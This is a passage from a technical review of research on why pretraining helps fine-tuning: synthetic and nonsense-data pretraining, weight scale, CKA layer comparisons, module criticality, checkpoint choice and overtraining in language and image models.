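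However, these statistics do not survive Neyshabur and colleagues' most extreme shuffling. Moving single pixels at random destroys the relationship between neighbouring pixels, which is most of what the covariance of a patch describes. The two experiments therefore support different claims about statistics, and the alignment found by Maennel and colleagues is unlikely to explain the speed advantage on shuffled pixels.

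Random-label pretraining can also slow later training, as it did with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes. Many neurons in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new images, which reduced the network's usable capacity. Widening the network reduced the problem.

### Pretraining on nonsense text

Text allows a stricter test, because researchers can invent a language that contains no knowledge. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, built one from 5,000 three-letter strings such as "aab". They combined these at random into sentences of 5 to 15 strings and made 100,000 documents from the sentences. They generated each document's summary with simple operations, such as copying its first sentence or every sentence that contained a certain keyword.

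They pretrained a small T5 model on these pairs and fine-tuned it on four real summarization datasets. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person:

| Starting weights | CNN/Daily Mail (news) | XSum (news) | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | Rotowire (basketball reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Pretrained on nonsense | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
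| Same operations on Wikipedia text | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| Standard pretrained T5 | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

On CNN/Daily Mail and Rotowire, which have longer summaries, pretraining on nonsense text gave an average of 95% of the gain from standard pretraining. On the other two datasets, it gave 37%. Krishna and colleagues suggest that much of the usual benefit comes from a better starting point for optimization, not from knowledge of language.

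A model can't learn about language from nonsense text, but it can still learn a useful operation, such as copying. Another pretraining task in the same study was to put shuffled sentences back in order. A model that had to write out the whole reordered document later scored 28.6 on CNN/Daily Mail. A model that only had to list the sentences' positions, which requires no copying, scored 7.2, lower than a randomly initialized model. The same change to a task of filling in missing words reduced the score from 34.5 to 10.2.

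An older type of network with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 from random weights and 29.8 after nonsense pretraining, so on news, nonsense pretraining seems to help T5 mainly by teaching it to copy. This is a form of feature reuse, but the reused feature is a procedure that works on any text.

Rotowire is better evidence for the optimization account. In one pretraining task, the model had to predict the second half of a nonsense document from the first half, which is impossible because the words are random. The model could learn little beyond the vocabulary and the format of sentences, yet its Rotowire score rose to 33.7, from 4.0 with a random start. When a random start performs this badly, almost any pretraining that makes the network trainable may produce a large gain.

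### How much is scale in a language model?

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, separated scale from learned operations more directly. They fine-tuned the same small T5 on six tasks, including summarization, reading comprehension and the translation of computer code. They scored each starting point on a scale where random weights are 0% and the standard pretrained T5 is 100%:

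| Starting weights | Average share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps on Wikipedia | 77% |
| Pretrained on LIME (substituting symbols by rules) | 67% |
| Pretrained on Set (removing repeated symbols) | 65% |
| Pretrained on copying the input | 46% |
| Random, with the means and standard deviations of the Set weights | 39% |
| Random, with one setting lowered throughout the network | 21% |

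The setting in the last row controls how strongly the network rescales its signals before each attention layer. Changing that one number gave a fifth of the benefit of a full pretraining run. Using only the statistics of the Set weights gave about three-fifths of the benefit of the weights themselves. Scale therefore explains a large part of the gain from synthetic pretraining, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of scale could recover the rest.

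Pretraining on real text still has an advantage. Ten thousand steps on Wikipedia, about 2% of the standard T5's pretraining steps, outperformed 30,000 steps on LIME. Text pretraining also did better on translating code and predicting chemical reactions, so its advantage isn't limited to language tasks.

### Procedural data before ordinary pretraining

More recent work trains models briefly on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated this data with simple algorithms, such as sorting symbols or removing duplicates. Their language models then reached the usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics problems they would otherwise have needed. On web text, 2.1 million artificial tokens replaced about 295 million ordinary ones.

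The warm-up also helped a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. More artificial data did not always help, so the rate of 140 to 1 applies only to a small initial amount. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that artificial data was no more efficient than text when it replaced text pretraining entirely.

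Jiang and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why pretraining on artificial sequences helps, using very small models that learned tasks such as addition and looking up values in a list. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence preserves their frequency but removed the benefit, so symbol frequency was not responsible. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their scale, also removed the benefit on every task except sorting, where part of it remained.

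Scale therefore mattered much less here than in the T5 experiments, plausibly because the T5 models trained very poorly from random weights and so had more to gain from better scaling. But the tasks and models also differed, and Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the weight-shuffling test on ordinary text.

The strongest evidence that models transfer a specific operation comes from *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026). Its warm-up task simulates a stack, a memory where only the most recent item can be removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack contains A and C. For comparison, they used the same input sequences with a queue, where the oldest item is removed first, leaving B and C.

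They trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on the stack task, then on ordinary text, and finally on questions that require combining several facts. The stack warm-up raised the smaller model's F1 score (0 to 100) by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, one of three sets of such questions. The gains came mostly on questions where each step depends on the answer to the one before. But the warm-up made little difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text, and it made the larger model slightly worse at it.

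The queue version gave similar results on ordinary text but did worse on the questions than no warm-up. Since the inputs were identical, their statistics can't explain the difference. It is also unlikely that the warm-up just made optimization easier in general, because that should have helped the models learn ordinary text.

Shinnick and colleagues took a smaller model that had to follow chains of up to four links, and either replaced the stack-trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance or shuffled them. Both versions did better than an ordinary random start, but neither came close to the near-perfect accuracy of the intact weights.

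Training on stacks helped most when it came before ordinary pretraining. It helped less when inserted partway through, and brought no average gain on the questions when it came afterwards. These results don't show whether the benefit comes from optimization or from a learned operation, since either could help later training on text. Training on stacks at the end may also have overwritten some of what the model had learned from text.

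### Final accuracy or training speed?

The evidence supports a different answer for each of the two benefits:

| What pretraining may transfer | Effect on final accuracy | Effect on training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the source data | probably the main source of gains on similar tasks | likely, but hard to separate from other causes |
| General operations, such as copying | large in some summarization tasks, smaller in question answering | faster learning of tasks that use them |
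| Relationships between neighbouring pixels | small | clear early in training |
| Distribution of pixel values | no separate evidence | possible, but confounded with the weights |
| Weight scale | some, mainly with little data or a poor random start | clear on medical images |

When training stops early, it is hard to tell whether pretraining improved final performance or only sped up learning, because a network that learns faster will score higher until the slower one catches up. This applies to the language models of Jiang and colleagues, which trained on a fixed amount of text, and possibly to the random T5 models, which had only 10,000 examples for some tasks. Faster learning can also come with lower final accuracy, as it did in Maennel and colleagues' random-label network.

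For images, the main gap is the lack of a direct test of whether pixel statistics or weight scale explains the benefit that pretraining still gives when pixels are shuffled. One could repeat the block-shuffling test with a third group of networks, which start from random weights that match the pretrained mean and variance in each layer. If these networks learned shuffled pixels as fast as the pretrained ones, scale would be enough to explain the benefit. If they were slower, one could also change the distribution of pixel values, for example by inverting the brightness, and see whether the pretrained networks lost their advantage.

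## Which layers and which stage of pretraining carry the benefit?

In image networks, the layers near the input hold the most general features, but the later layers also give fine-tuning a better starting point. Fine-tuning becomes faster early in pretraining, while its final accuracy keeps improving for much longer. Pretraining some small language models for too long can make them worse after fine-tuning.

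### Comparing layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score used earlier on the X-ray networks, compares one layer at a time. The experimenter runs the same inputs through two networks and records the layer's outputs in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the usual linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

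where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both networks, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that rotating the outputs or multiplying them all by one number leaves the score unchanged. Reordering the neurons makes no difference either, so the two networks' neurons need not match one to one.

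Neyshabur and colleagues calculated these scores for ResNet-50 networks trained on the CheXpert X-rays:

| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned network and checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two networks trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

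At every depth, the fine-tuned networks were more like each other than like the checkpoint. Their similarity must therefore come partly from changing the pretrained features in similar ways, not only from retaining them. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuned weights move partly in the same direction.

The decline with depth is less regular on clipart, where the CKA similarity between two fine-tuned networks was 0.43, 0.19, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.12. Small differences between these scores mean little. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so a score from a limited sample of neurons and inputs can be systematically wrong.

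A high score can also hide an important difference, because the features with the largest variance dominate the score. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1. Another network shares the first feature but has an unrelated second one, also with a variance of 1. The score is 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999, even if the networks' answers depend entirely on the second feature.

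### Moving a layer back towards its start

To test whether each layer's training matters, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, then reset its modules (here, single layers) to their starting weights one at a time. Resetting a module hardly affected the training error in most cases, but for a few "critical" modules the error rose sharply. CKA similarity between the original and altered networks did not identify these modules, because it fell only gradually when one was reset.

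They then defined a measure that also covers partial resets. If module i has starting weights θᵢ⁰ and trained weights θᵢᶠ, the weights in between are

θᵢ(α) = (1 − α)·θᵢ⁰ + α·θᵢᶠ,

so α = 1 gives the trained module and α = 0 the original one. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight and measure the average training error of the whole network. The module's criticality is

μᵢ = min over α and σ of α²·‖θᵢᶠ − θᵢ⁰‖² / σ², with the average error at most ε and α and σ between 0 and 1.

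The numerator is the squared distance remaining between the module and its starting weights, and the denominator is the variance of the noise it tolerates at that point. Criticality is therefore low if the module can move most of the way back and still tolerate a lot of noise. Chatterji and colleagues picture a ball pushed along a valley from the trained weights towards the starting ones, where a wide valley lets a large ball get far.

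Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. If the first can be moved back to α = 0.2 with noise of 0.1, its criticality is 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. If the second can only be moved back to α = 0.9 with noise of 0.02, its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0004 = 202,500, about 500 times as high.

A fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained weights, so low criticality means a layer's pretrained weights would still do nearly as well as its fine-tuned ones. Neyshabur and colleagues applied the measure to CheXpert with some changes, such as scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights. The valleys became tighter towards the output, so later layers tolerated less movement and noise. The researchers take this as evidence that feature reuse happens mainly near the input.

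The output layer was critical in fine-tuned networks because it starts with random weights, so resetting it destroys what it learned. The first layer was also critical, which breaks the trend. Every later layer depends on its output, so a small mismatch there may do damage throughout the network.

In networks trained from scratch, the width of a layer's loss valley changed partway between its starting and trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the layer may have moved to another basin there, but they leave the question open.

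### Why general layers are not the only useful ones

The claim that early layers are general goes back to Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new, randomly initialized layers on top to classify the images in B.

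If a network with layers copied from the A network performed as well on B as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general. As a control, the researchers also copied layers from the B network itself. Any drop in performance in this control could not come from features specific to A's classes.

| Last layer copied | Copied from the B network | Copied from the A network |
|---|---|---|
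| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss |
| 6 or 7 | almost no loss | clear loss |

The control shows that the performance drop at the middle layers came mostly from separating layers that had adapted to each other, because the new layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. Features too specific to A were the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. A drop in performance after freezing a layer therefore does not by itself show that the layer's features are specific to the old task.

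When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them, networks with layers from A did better than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 2.1 when at least five layers came from A. Longer training does not explain this, since networks with fine-tuned layers from B had trained for just as long and did not improve in the same way. So layers too specific to work when frozen can still be a good starting point. The estimates are rough, though, because training each network took 9.5 days and the researchers could run only a few per layer.

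### Fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned networks from checkpoints saved throughout ImageNet pretraining. The gain in training speed levelled off after about 10 epochs of pretraining (passes through ImageNet). Final accuracy on photographs and clipart kept improving until about epoch 60. On quickdraw, pretraining helped accuracy much less, and the gain levelled off at about epoch 10.

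A checkpoint's ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to how well fine-tuning from it would work. ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate fell, but fine-tuning worked about equally well from checkpoints 29, 30 and 31, and again from 59, 60 and 61. Checkpoints also became noticeably better for fine-tuning on photographs and clipart during periods when ImageNet accuracy had stopped rising.

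Like the block-shuffling test, the difference in timing suggests that speed and accuracy have different sources. Ten epochs may be enough to give the weights a suitable scale and simple features such as edges, which may be all that quickdraw sketches can use. Photographs and clipart would also benefit from more detailed features that take longer to learn.

Neyshabur and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their view, early checkpoints lie outside the basin of the fully pretrained network, and once pretraining enters that basin, later checkpoints bring little further benefit. But they observed only the plateau. They did not measure when pretraining enters the basin, which would have required interpolating between networks fine-tuned from different checkpoints.

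A single entry into a basin also does not easily explain the timing, because speed levelled off about 50 epochs before accuracy on photographs did. The copying experiment by Frankle and colleagues came closer to measuring when a network enters its basin. Its threshold for ResNet-50, epoch 18, matches neither plateau, though the copies did not switch to a new task. A network could also enter its final basin early and keep improving its features there.

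One could test the basin explanation by fine-tuning a network from each pretraining checkpoint and measuring the loss barrier between it and a network fine-tuned from the last checkpoint. If the explanation is right, the barrier should disappear at about the checkpoint where accuracy levels off.

### Which layers change in language models

Fine-tuning also changes language models most near the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, and Mistral-7B, with their official instruction-tuned versions. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. These scores are much higher than those on X-rays, but they are based on representations averaged over whole texts, which may hide changes in how the model represents individual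 words.

Yet the layers that change most are not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model's layers into five equal blocks and added LoRA's trainable matrices to only some blocks, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. On school mathematics problems, training only the second block of the 7B model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for all five. In the 1B model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all five.

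*DiaBlo* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama3-8B on the same problems, using a method that trains only part of each weight matrix:

| Layers trained | 0–7 | 8–15 | 16–23 | 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.7% | 58.9% | 40.5% | 31.6% |

The earliest layers were the best ones to train in Llama3-8B but among the worst in OLMo2. Training only the last layers worked badly in both studies.

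Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most are the ones a task depends on. They fully fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find the important connections, they masked key information in the input, such as the words that express sentiment, and estimated how the resulting change in each connection would affect the answer. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but how much a layer changed was only weakly related to its importance for the task.

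One reason may be that a layer's output reflects the changes in all the layers before it, so differences can build up with depth. The structure of the pretrained model also affects which layers change most. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these layers are the same for different tasks and can be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

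These experiments show which layers are useful to adapt, but not which ones carry the benefit of pretraining. Testing that would require replacing the pretrained weights of some layers with random ones before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the original and tuned versions of their models, but in the 13B model, the changes they report on a test of general knowledge were at most 0.3 percentage points, too small to rank the layers.

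### Can pretraining go on too long?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B from several pretraining checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

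The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A 7B OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion, so the problem may depend on the amount of text relative to model size. If the threshold grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 7B model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. That is a guess, since nobody has located the threshold for a model that size.

The public OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens.

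They explain this with a simplified linear network that has two layers and learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the pretraining loss by s². But noise added to the weights now disturbs that feature too, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The net change is

(2dγ² − s)·s.

With 2dγ² = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and the disturbance adds back 1, so the disturbed model still improves. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04, and the disturbance adds 0.10. Once only weak features are left, further pretraining improves the original model but makes the disturbed one worse.

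Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put more of the blame on the falling learning rate. Gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so lowering η allows training to settle in more sharply curved regions. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, was pretrained at a learning rate that stayed constant until the final stretch, then fell. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Fine-tuning also began to erase more of its general abilities at that point.

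Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and the final learning rate can't explain the results for the small models because it was zero for all of them. But longer runs did spend more steps at low rates, so both the amount of text and the learning rate may contribute. Greater sensitivity would also be consistent with the less stable fine-tuning of later MultiBERT checkpoints, although neither study of overtraining measured barriers between runs.

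The harm also depends on how fine-tuning is done. Rofin and colleagues compared models fine-tuned to the same training loss and found that those trained at lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from long pretraining when training moves gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, or when the training data includes some pretraining text throughout. A checkpoint that seems overtrained may therefore still be a good starting point for gentler fine-tuning.
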